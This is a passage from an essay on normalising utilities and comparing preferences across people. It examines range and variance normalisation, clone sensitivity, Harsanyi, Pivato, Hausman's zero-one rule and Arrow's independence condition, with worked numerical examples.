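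This is a serious objection to setting the range over every possible option, because such a range doesn't reflect how rare the extremes are. It's much weaker against broad range normalisation, which uses the average range across the decisions an agent might face. Suppose the family has four members, each decision offers one honest and one dishonest option, and a few decisions offer a choice between the two utilitarian extremes. Sophie should lie if the average utilitarian range is below about 400 lives, which allows about one decision in 50 million to involve the extremes. Broad variance normalisation, which uses the average variance, requires these decisions to be far rarer, at most about one in 2.5 quadrillion, because squaring gives them more weight.

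For factored utilities, the range over whole strategies is the probability-weighted average of the ranges for each observation, so Armstrong's method already behaves like the broad version.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* argued that variance is more practical than the range because one can estimate variance from a sample of policies instead of searching through them all. But when utilities factor, the range is also easy to find, since the agent can find the best and worst response to each observation separately.

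### Changing the measure over strategies

Counting all strategies equally is only a default, and it is unclear what "a random strategy" means. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong asks whether a random policy picks among outcomes or types random outputs. If it types random outputs, options with shorter names would come up more often. A defender of variance might therefore attribute the split-world result to the uniform measure.

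The fault disappears if the measure for the split world gives positive probability only to plans that respond to red and blue cars in the same way. The variance of u is then 1/16 again. The difficulty is deciding which observations are duplicates. Suppose the agent acquires a one-in-a-billion credence in a theory on which it matters whether its action matches the colour of the car. Red and blue are no longer duplicates, so the measure must treat the responses as independent, and u's weight relative to v jumps by a factor of √2. The normalisation of u is no longer individual, because it depends on a theory unrelated to u or v. The rule also violates continuity, since the jump is the same size however small the new credence is.

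Judging duplicates separately for each theory avoids the dependence on other theories, but a small change in a theory's values can still change its variance sharply. If u values the good action at 1 after a red car and 1.001 after a blue one, the two observations are no longer duplicates for u, and u's variance drops by half.

Work on near-duplicates in other fields offers a way to smooth these jumps. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) constructs weights for points in Euclidean space that change only slightly when someone adds a near-copy. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extend the idea to any measure of distance, to stop floods of similar posts from dominating a news feed. Their simplest method links all items within some radius of each other, groups items that have the same links, and gives every group equal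 weight. It then averages the resulting weights over a range of radii.

Suppose strategy 3 from the cloning example has a near-copy at a distance of 0.01, and the radii run from 0 to 1. Strategy 3 and its copy form one group at radii above 0.01, so together they get 33.5% of the weight, compared with 50% under uniform counting.

This method needs a distance between strategies, which Berriaud and colleagues leave the user to choose. A distance based on how many responses two plans share doesn't help, because renaming actions preserves it and can turn any plan into any other, so the method's symmetry condition makes all the weights equal again. A distance based on utilities requires comparing a gap under u with a gap under v, and that comparison needs the common scale that the measure was meant to supply.

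Even perfect treatment of clones wouldn't solve the split-world problem. The plans that respond well to only one colour are clones of each other under u, but they lie halfway between the best and worst plans and duplicate neither. If the three levels of u get equal weight, its variance is 1/24 instead of 1/16, and u still gains about 22% in weight. An axiom about duplicates isn't enough to exclude the halfway plans, which requires an axiom about redundancy.

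The same dependence on other people's preferences appears in voting theory. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, criticises the Borda count because it is sensitive to clones and inferior options. To fix this, Nehring proposes weighting the alternatives unequally, with weights that depend on the whole preference profile.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested drawing the preferred policy of a random theory instead of a random policy. Armstrong's random dictator method uses this measure. It ignores policies that aren't preferred under any theory, and clones and irrelevant observations have no effect when each theory has a single preferred policy. They can matter when a theory has several. In the split world, v is indifferent to everything that happens in world 1, so its preferred policies include some that respond differently to red and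 blue cars. With random tie-breaking and equal credences, adding the cars reduces the variance of u under this measure from 3/64 to 1/32.

Because the method double-counts credence, it also makes similar theories reinforce each other. If nine of ten equally likely theories agree, and each side's favourite policy is the other side's worst, the nine together outweigh the tenth by 81 to 1.

### Volume instead of counting

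Measuring policies by volume, as Alamdari and colleagues do for the Borda count, is another alternative to counting strategies equally. Their max-quantile rule scores a policy for each person by the share of policies, measured by volume, that the person considers no better. It then selects the policy whose lowest score is highest. Some policy always scores at least 1/e, or about 37%, for everyone.

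In simulations where five people each cared about a different warehouse, the max-quantile rule produced a Gini index (a standard measure of inequality) of 0.02, compared with 0.44 for adding up the raw rewards. But the simulations deliberately put the rewards on different scales, so this comparison doesn't show that the rule is fairer than adding range-normalised rewards.

Measuring policies by volume doesn't solve the problem of clones. Suppose one person wants action A and another wants action B. Max-quantile takes each action half the time. If B has a clone that the second person likes equally, policies that rarely choose A make up more of the volume. Max-quantile then chooses A only 29% of the time, because by its measure that satisfies both people equally.

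Splitting the world also causes trouble for the volume version of the Borda count, but in the opposite direction from variance normalisation. Suppose u and v now belong to two people, who still conflict in the small third world. Before the cars appear, the method gives each person their favourite action in the world they care about and randomises equally in world 3. Once the cars appear, it chooses u's preferred action in world 3 less than 4% of the time. Far fewer policies are now near the top of u's ranking, because a policy must respond well to both colours to get there. A further gain for u therefore moves a policy past very little of the volume in that ranking.

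Ariel Procaccia, one of the three people who developed the volume approach, later applied volume to near-duplicates. Berriaud and colleagues report that in 2025 he and others proposed weighting each alternative by the volume of the region closer to it than to any other alternative. The proposal concerns human feedback used to train AI models, not policies that respond to observations.

Two other papers combine several people's rewards without any measure over policies. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses generalised p-means, a family of averages that runs from the smallest value to the largest and includes the ordinary mean. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats writing a joint statement as a series of small decisions and maximises the product of people's utilities. In a small simulation, no group could do better by breaking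 away from the resulting policy, whereas the policy that maximised the sum became easy to block as opinions grew more polarised. Clones and irrelevant observations can't affect either method, because they don't change the best achievable average or product. But most p-means require everyone's rewards to be on a common scale, and the product requires a zero point for each person.

### Adding deviations instead of variances

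A defender of variance could also keep uniform counting within each observation and change how the observations combine, as the summed-deviation rule does. Splitting world 1 then replaces one deviation of ¼ with two of ⅛, so the total for u and its weight stay the same. Uneven splits don't change them either, because the probabilities of the parts still add up to the original probability.

A method can respect the structure of plans and still fail this test. Dividing each theory by its largest standard deviation respects the same symmetries, but the split reduces u's largest standard deviation from ¼ to ⅛, which doubles u's weight.

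Broad variance normalisation also passes if each observation counts as a separate decision. The average variance of u is ½ × ¼ = ⅛ before the split and ¼ × ¼ + ¼ × ¼ = ⅛ afterwards. Armstrong's criticism therefore applies to variance over whole plans but not to the version preferred in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The voting-power argument also supports the broad version. An agent with factored utilities chooses its response to each observation separately, so a theory's expected gain from extra credence is an average of its gains after each observation, weighted by probability rather than probability squared.

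Unlike the summed-deviation rule, broad variance requires the probability of each observation as a separate input. A 10% chance of gaining 20 adds five times as much to the average variance as a 50% chance of gaining 4, although both contribute equally to a plan.

Both rules still fail cloning indifference. With only one observation, they reduce to ordinary variance normalisation, so adding a clone of strategy 3 again makes strategy 2 win. Replacing the standard deviation for each observation with the range would fix this, but summing those ranges is the same as range normalisation over whole plans.

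## Comparing people through the structure of their preferences

Range normalisation compares people using only their best and worst values. The commenter who rejected full symmetry thought that everyday comparisons draw on more than these values. The commenter wrote that two people's preferences tend to have similar structures, except that each person's preferences centre largely on their own life. This similarity seems to help us judge that the difference between two outcomes matters more to one person than to the other. The commenter wasn't sure this description made sense, but one can make it exact.

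### Exchanging two people's places

An outcome is a pair (a, b), where a describes Alice's circumstances and b describes Bob's. The exchange map π sends (a, b) to (b, a), so each of them gets the other's circumstances. If u_A is a utility function for Alice and u_A∘π represents Bob's preferences, then Bob's preferences are Alice's carried over by π, and we can put the two on one scale by choosing u_B = u_A∘π.

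Suppose Alice values being ill at 0, being well at 8 and being on holiday at 10. She rates Bob's circumstances on the same scale and adds a tenth of that value to her own. Bob does the same with his circumstances and Alice's. Their savings can pay for either Bob's medicine or Alice's holiday.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: both are well | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Holiday: Alice is on holiday, Bob is ill | 10 | 1 |
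| Holiday with places exchanged: Alice is ill, Bob is on holiday | 1 | 10 |

If the holiday is chosen over the medicine, Alice gains 1.2 and Bob loses 7.8. Bob's choices would fit any positive multiple of his column, so they can't determine the size of his loss on their own. The third row sets it at 7.8 because Alice would lose that much if the exchanged outcome replaced the medicine. The comparison between two people is now a comparison within Alice's preferences, which her choices between lotteries can reveal. She would give up the medicine outcome for a gamble between the holiday and the exchanged outcome only if her chance of the holiday were above 87%.

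The medicine has a total utility of 17.6, and the holiday has 11. Since u_B(x) = u_A(π(x)), each total is twice Alice's expected utility from an even chance of being in her own place or Bob's. Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone, would therefore also choose the medicine. But while the observer has to imagine being Bob, Alice only has to imagine being in his circumstances.

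Equal weights also follow from an axiom much weaker than full symmetry. Suppose a rule must respect swapping Alice and Bob both as people with preferences and as parts of the outcomes at once, like the joint permutations for a club whose members are also its candidates. This swap turns u_A into u_B and u_B into u_A, so it leaves the inputs unchanged. The aggregate a·u_A + b·u_B must then express the same preferences as b·u_A + a·u_B, which requires a = b. Armstrong's permutation argument reached a similar conclusion from any reshuffling that matched the values. The swap keeps each person's life intact, so the complaint about scrambled plans doesn't apply to it.

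### Which maps fix the scale

Other one-to-one maps might also carry Alice's preferences to Bob's, but if the set of outcomes is finite, they all give the same scale. Suppose that π and ρ are two such maps. Then u_A∘π and u_A∘ρ represent the same preferences, so one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Both take exactly the values that u_A takes, so they have the same maximum and minimum, and the multiple must be 1 and the constant 0. Range normalisation gives the same scale, since it makes the two ranges equal. The argument also works for infinitely many outcomes if utility is bounded above and below.

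Comparing people through the structure of their preferences can fail when utility has no bounds. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about their own wealth, and their utility is the logarithm of that wealth. Squaring every amount of money doubles its logarithm, so it leaves preferences over lotteries unchanged. For example, Alice is indifferent between $100 for certain and an even chance of $10 or $1,000. She is also indifferent when these amounts are squared, between $10,000 for certain and an even chance of $100 or $1,000,000.

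Two different maps carry Alice's preferences to Bob's. The ordinary exchange sends (a, b) to (b, a) and gives u_B = log b. The other map sends (a, b) to (b², √a) and gives u_B = 2 log b. Applying either map twice restores every outcome. Suppose a policy can either triple Alice's wealth or double Bob's. In natural logarithms, tripling her wealth is worth 1.10. Doubling his is worth 0.69 under the ordinary exchange, so the policy should triple Alice's wealth, but 1.39 under the other map, so it should double Bob's.

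To exclude the squaring map, we have to specify which structure a map must preserve. We could require it to preserve addition, so that mapping the sum of two amounts of money gives the same result as mapping each amount and then adding. Squaring fails because the square of 1 + 1 is 4, while the squares of 1 and 1 add up to 2. The maps that meet this requirement multiply all wealth by a constant, which only adds a constant to its logarithm, so the scale of utility is fixed. This isn't a general solution. If Alice and Bob valued wealth at its square root, quadrupling every amount would preserve addition and still double utility. We would then have to require that a dollar for Alice correspond to a dollar for Bob.

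The smallest difference a person can notice provides another structure. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* points out that people cannot detect very small differences, and that including this threshold in a model makes a person's utility function almost unique. Suppose Alice and Bob each just notice a 1% change in wealth. There are about 70 noticeable steps between $100 and $200, but about 139 between their squares, $10,000 and $40,000. Squaring changes the number of steps, so it no longer counts as a match. Counting steps can also provide a common unit for people whose preferences don't match at all.

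### Approximate likeness

Real people rarely match exactly. Suppose Bob values illness, health and a holiday at 0, 7 and 10, while Alice's values are still 0, 8 and 10, and ignore their concern for each other. No rescaling makes the two lists equal. If recovering from illness matters equally to both, we should multiply Bob's values by 8/7, or about 1.14. If going on holiday when well matters equally to both, we should multiply Bob's values by 2/3. Matching the whole range from illness to holiday gives a multiplier of 1.

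Some decisions don't depend on which multiplier is right. If the choice is between medicine for Bob and a holiday for Alice, Bob gains between 4.7 and 8 and Alice gains 2, so the medicine ranks higher. But if both are ill and the choice is between curing Alice and giving Bob a cure followed by a holiday, Alice gains 8 and Bob gains between 6.7 and 11.4, so the near-matches leave the two options unranked.

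Amartya Sen proposed a ranking of this kind around 1970. He let the weights on people's utilities vary within limits and ranked one policy above another only if it came out better under every permitted set of weights. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Sen's question whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Suppose Nero gained one unit of utility and a million others lost one unit each. Their total loss would outweigh Nero's gain even if a unit for Nero were worth a thousand units for anyone else.

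Sen's approach takes the limits on the weights as given. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, starts one step earlier, with an incomplete ordering of psychophysical states, each of which combines a psychology, including tastes and beliefs, with physical circumstances such as health and wealth. When two states share a psychology, the ordering must follow that psychology's preferences. It must also meet a condition on comparisons between people. For any two people, whatever the first person's circumstances, there must be some circumstances in which the second would be at least as well off as the first, and some in which the second would be no better off. These circumstances may be extreme, and the ordering can leave everything in between unranked.

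To rank societies, Pivato treats each one as a lottery that offers an equal chance of being any of its members, with that member's psychology and circumstances. One society is at least as good as another if the incomplete ordering, extended to lotteries, ranks its lottery at least as high. In many cases, this means having a higher average under every utility function that fits the interpersonal comparisons. Every social ranking that satisfies Pivato's axioms must include all the comparisons in this "approximate utilitarian" ranking. When Alice and Bob keep the same psychologies in every option, only the multiplier matters. If one option were therapy that changed Bob's tastes, we would also need to compare levels of well-being, because Bob before therapy and Bob after it are different types of person in the model.

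### When near-matches disagree

The cautious response to conflicting near-matches is to keep only the comparisons shared by all the orderings they produce. The result is called the meet of the orderings. Pivato shows that if every ordering respects each person's preferences about their own circumstances, the meet does too. But each further match can only remove comparisons, so one far-fetched match can make the ranking nearly useless.

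Whether we can be less cautious depends on why the ordering is incomplete. On what Pivato calls the epistemological interpretation, there is a true and complete ordering that we don't fully know. We could then assign probabilities to the matches and maximise expected utility. One of the models in the 2009 paper treats the utility function as random. On the metaphysical interpretation, there is no fact about how the unranked cases compare, so we have nothing to assign probabilities to.

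Averaging over matches also needs a common unit. Suppose Bob's unit is worth half of Alice's under one match and twice Alice's under another, and the two matches are equally likely. Bob's unit is then worth 1.25 of Alice's on average, but Alice's unit is also worth 1.25 of Bob's on average. Garrabrant's example of the human and the chicken had the same problem.

Near-matches are most convincing between people who are very alike, and Pivato explores building global comparisons from these local ones. Part of the evidence for local comparisons is that people make them within their own lives. Someone who says "I enjoy playing the piano more than I did as a teenager" is comparing two psychologies, as is someone deciding whether to start psychotherapy or take an addictive drug. If each person can judge accurately among nearby types, overlapping judgements might allow comparisons between types that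 are far apart.

The local comparisons must be consistent for this to work. If Bob's unit is worth two of Alice's and Carol's is worth three of Bob's, then Carol's must be worth six of Alice's. With exact matches and finitely many outcomes, consistency is automatic, because applying one map after another gives a map from Alice's preferences to Carol's. Near-matches may be inconsistent, and their errors multiply. If each link can be off by 10%, a chain of twenty links can be off by a factor of almost seven.

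Narens and Luce (1983), in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability*, propose this kind of consistency as an empirical test. Each pair among three people agrees on whose preferences are stronger, without the third person's involvement, and the researcher then checks whether the three agreements are consistent with each other. Narens and Luce expect that they usually won't be. Their support is the common experience of introducing two friends who don't get along as predicted, which is suggestive but doesn't measure how often such agreements are inconsistent.

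### Alike underneath

Harsanyi believed that comparisons could rest on a likeness deeper than matching preferences. In Harsanyi (2008), *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the utility that person i gets from resources Aᵢ is

Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ),

where Rᵢ lists the psychological characteristics that result from i's genes, education and experience. The function V stands for the psychological laws that turn resources and characteristics into utility. Since Rᵢ includes everything that makes people's tastes differ, V is the same for everyone. If Alice and Bob have the same characteristics, the same resources give them the same utility, as under the exchange map. If their characteristics differ, V can still compare them.

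In practice, we know V only roughly. Harsanyi expected significant errors, especially about people from very different cultures, and thought that some cases might be hopeless. An observer who doesn't enjoy an esoteric form of abstract art may never find out whether its admirers really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. But possible errors don't make comparisons meaningless, and Harsanyi thought that few important decisions depended on such cases.

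A more serious difficulty is that one entry in Rᵢ might be a general intensity that multiplies all of a person's utilities. Its value would never affect what the person chooses, so no study of choices could reveal it. Two people might then have identical preferences but different characteristics.

Simulating another person's mind leads to the same difficulty. Narens and Luce suppose that Alice and Bob each compare their own utility with a model of the other's. If Alice's model doubles Bob's utilities and Bob's model halves Alice's, then Alice compares u_A(x) with 2u_B(y), while Bob compares ½u_A(x) with u_B(y). They always agree, and would still agree if the factors were 200 and 1/200. Two people who always agree about who wants something more may therefore have settled on a shared convention. Narens and Luce conjecture that the convention depends on accidents, such as where the two people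 started and the order of their experiences.

The exchange map selects one model, in which Bob's utilities are those Alice would have in his circumstances. But Narens and Luce argue that a unique scale can be an accident and need not reflect any true comparison.

### Preferences about being someone else

In a third approach, people compare whole lives. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) gives the example of Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Someone might prefer being Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating meat to being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, and eating fish. This is an extended preference. The exchange map puts Alice in Bob's circumstances but keeps her tastes, whereas in an extended preference she would have Bob's tastes too. One person's extended preferences over lotteries are enough to put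 everybody on a common scale.

People's extended preferences differ, which makes it difficult to base interpersonal comparisons on them. Harsanyi held that everyone ultimately has the same extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman reject this because well-informed and consistent people can still have different values. In their example, Olga and Neil have opposite preferences between an academic's life and a banker's. Greaves and Lederman accept that extended preferences make sense, but argue that using them for interpersonal comparisons leads to one of three bad results if a theory equates well-being with the satisfaction of preferences.

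If other people's extended preferences can differ from Makena's about how good different versions of her life are, the theory can override her preferences about her own life. The theory can avoid this by requiring that rational people never prefer the worse of two lives. But if rational people may still disagree about different people's lives, as Olga and Neil do, neither of the lives they disagree about can count as better. If even one rational person regards education as a curse, an educated life is incomparable with an otherwise identical uneducated one.

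The remaining possibility is to count people as rational only if their preferences match the facts about which lives are better. All rational people then agree, but the theory also defines those facts by what rational people prefer. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that a rational person believes it, while defining a rational person as someone with true beliefs about mathematics.

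They see more promise in two other approaches. A primitivist treats strength of desire as a basic fact that can be compared between people. A structuralist derives comparisons from the shape of each person's preference ordering, as the commenter suggested. In their example of structuralism, two options have the same value if they hold the same position in two people's rankings, so Alice's third-worst option is as good for her as Bob's third-worst is for him.

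### Hausman and the zero-one rule

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, objects to comparing people by counting positions in their preference rankings. The number of options ranked below a given one depends on how finely we divide the options, and once lotteries are allowed, there are infinitely many above and below any intermediate option. Rankings alone therefore give at most three comparable positions: top, bottom and somewhere in between.

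Utilities with upper and lower bounds allow more comparisons between people. Hausman argues that if well-being consists in the satisfaction of preferences, the only correct method is range normalisation, which philosophers call the zero-one rule. Economists had usually defended this rule as fair, but Hausman doesn't mention fairness in his argument. At the bottom of their scales, neither Ira nor Jill has any preferences satisfied, so Jill can't have less preference satisfaction than Ira. Anyone who says that the bottom of her scale is lower than the bottom of his is bringing in some other quantity.

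In a second argument, Jill's preferences become identical to Ira's without changing her welfare. If the bottom of her scale had been lower than the bottom of his before the change, her welfare would have to both change and stay the same. This contradiction depends on the assumption that two people with identical preferences are equally well off at the same point on their scales. Anyone who thinks that two people with identical preferences can hold them with different intensity will reject that assumption, so the argument can't refute their view.

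Hausman considers the zero-one rule ethically unacceptable and concludes that well-being can't be the satisfaction of preferences. The scale covers everything a person has thought of, not just the available options, so imagining a better or worse outcome can change the result. Suppose Bob values illness, health and a holiday at 0, 8 and 10, as Alice does, and then imagines a paradise that he values at 20. His range doubles, and falling ill now lowers his position on the zero-one scale by 0.4 instead of 0.8. A near-match based on ordinary life would leave out the paradise, so Bob's illness would still be as important as Alice's. In a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that the rule would make a bacterium's going from its worst state to its best as important as a human's doing so. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have morally relevant preferences.

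Weintraub (1996), in a reply with the same title, argues that Hausman's case for the zero-one rule fails. Weintraub also argues against the premise that a conception of well-being is untenable if it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons, because that premise would undermine other plausible conceptions of the good.

The zero-one rule can't compare people when utility is unbounded, as it is when utility is logarithmic in wealth. The exchange map can, but only if we accept that a dollar for Alice corresponds to a dollar for Bob.

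### Same structure, different intensity

The economist William Stanley Jevons stated the main objection in 1871, in a passage that Narens and Luce quote. One mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but nobody could discover this if the ratio were the same for every feeling. Counting noticeable steps doesn't help if the threshold for noticing grows by the same ratio.

One reply is that likeness is evidence. Alice and Bob have similar bodies and brains and respond to illness in similar ways, so a hidden factor of a thousand between them would be strange. I. M. D. Little, another economist whom Narens and Luce quote, thought that behaviour, including speech, was good evidence about other minds. He considered it nonsense to suppose that someone who looks and acts miserable for years might secretly be the happiest of all. On this view, the exchange map gives an estimate that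 further evidence could overturn. The ordinary exchange is also better than the squaring map, because illness probably affects similar bodies in similar ways, while there is no comparable reason to pair $100 in Alice's hands with $10,000 in Bob's.

Another reply is that equality between people simply is this likeness in the structure of their preferences, so there is no hidden intensity for us to miss. Hausman's argument about the bottom of the scale takes this view of preference satisfaction. Greaves defended Harsanyi in a similar way, but only on measuring well-being within one life. Applied to comparisons between people, this reply answers Jevons completely. But it also implies that where several maps fit, nothing outside people's preferences can decide between them, and that where none fits, there may be no fact about how the people compare.

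In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) treats interpersonal comparisons as ethical preferences for some kinds of people over others, such as the healthy over the sick or the educated over the ignorant. These preferences express what society gains by healing the sick and teaching the ignorant, and don't imply contempt for either. On this view, giving matched people equal scales is a decision to treat them alike. Since nobody could act on Jevons's hidden factor, it wouldn't count against that decision.

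People with unusual preferences pose a problem for all these views, because someone who would give up health and comfort to finish a cathedral may have no close match. But part of such a person's preferences may still match other people's. Suppose Alice and Bob value their own lives identically, with a range of 10, but Bob also cares about a remote glacier, whose survival adds 10 to his utility. Exchanging places doesn't affect the glacier, so the map can match only the part of each utility function that concerns the person's own life. On the resulting scale, Bob's illness matters as much as Alice's, and his total range is twice hers. Range normalisation would instead halve his utilities, so his illness would count half as much as Alice's because he cares about the glacier.

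Matching the personal parts seems right for the illness, but it gives more total influence to people with more causes. Greaves and Lederman note that theories of well-being usually count only self-regarding preferences, because a wish to help a charity needn't be about the donor's own good. Counting only those preferences would remove the glacier from calculating Bob's welfare, but also from a decision about the glacier, where his wishes might deserve some weight. Moral theories are a harder case because they have no lives to exchange.

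### Why these comparisons violate Arrow's condition

Every method based on the structure of preferences looks beyond the two options in dispute. Dhillon and Mertens open *Relative Utilitarianism* by saying that to show A prefers x to y more strongly than B prefers y to x, we need to know how both compare x and y "not only to each other but also to other alternatives".

In the first example, Alice preferred the holiday and Bob preferred the medicine. We found that Bob had more at stake by using Alice's attitude to being ill herself, which neither option involved. Now suppose both come to regard illness as a minor nuisance, so that illness, health and a holiday are worth 0, 1 and 10. Their preferences still match under the exchange map. Alice still prefers the holiday, now by 8.9, and Bob still prefers the medicine, but only by 0.1. The total is 11 for the holiday and 2.2 for the medicine,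 so the decision reverses. Arrow's condition forbids this reversal because neither person has changed their ranking of the two options.

The judgement of Solomon shows the conflict without any numbers. Two women claim a baby, and Solomon adds a third option, cutting the baby in half. *Individual and Social Welfare* credits the example to Piotr Dworczak.

| | First woman's ranking | Second woman's ranking | Solomon's choice |
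|---|---|---|---|
| First case | Hers, the other's, cut | Hers, cut, the other's | First woman |
| Second case | Hers, cut, the other's | Hers, the other's, cut | Second woman |

In both cases, each woman most wants the baby for herself, so Arrow's condition requires the same ranking of the two women's claims. But the second case is the first with the women exchanged, both as claimants and as possible recipients. A rule that respects this exchange must reverse its ranking of the two claims. A rule can satisfy both requirements only by declaring a tie, so it must ignore which woman would rather lose the baby than see it killed.

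Pearce extends the point to any sympathetic observer who reasons about uncertainty in the standard Bayesian way. The observer knows how people rank the options but not what each option would be like for them, and considers every combination of rankings possible. If the observer also respects unanimity and treats people symmetrically, the resulting social ranking satisfies all of Arrow's requirements other than independence, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence. Pearce concludes that every such observer will find the information that independence excludes useful.

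A weaker version of independence can still hold once there is a common scale. Hammond suggests that Arrow should have called the original condition "independence of irrelevant personal comparisons". The weaker condition allows the ranking of x and y to depend also on interpersonal comparisons that concern x and y. In the first example, the ranking of the medicine and the holiday would then depend only on Alice's gain of 1.2 and Bob's loss of 7.8. Alice's attitude to her own illness would matter only for establishing that those two numbers share a unit.
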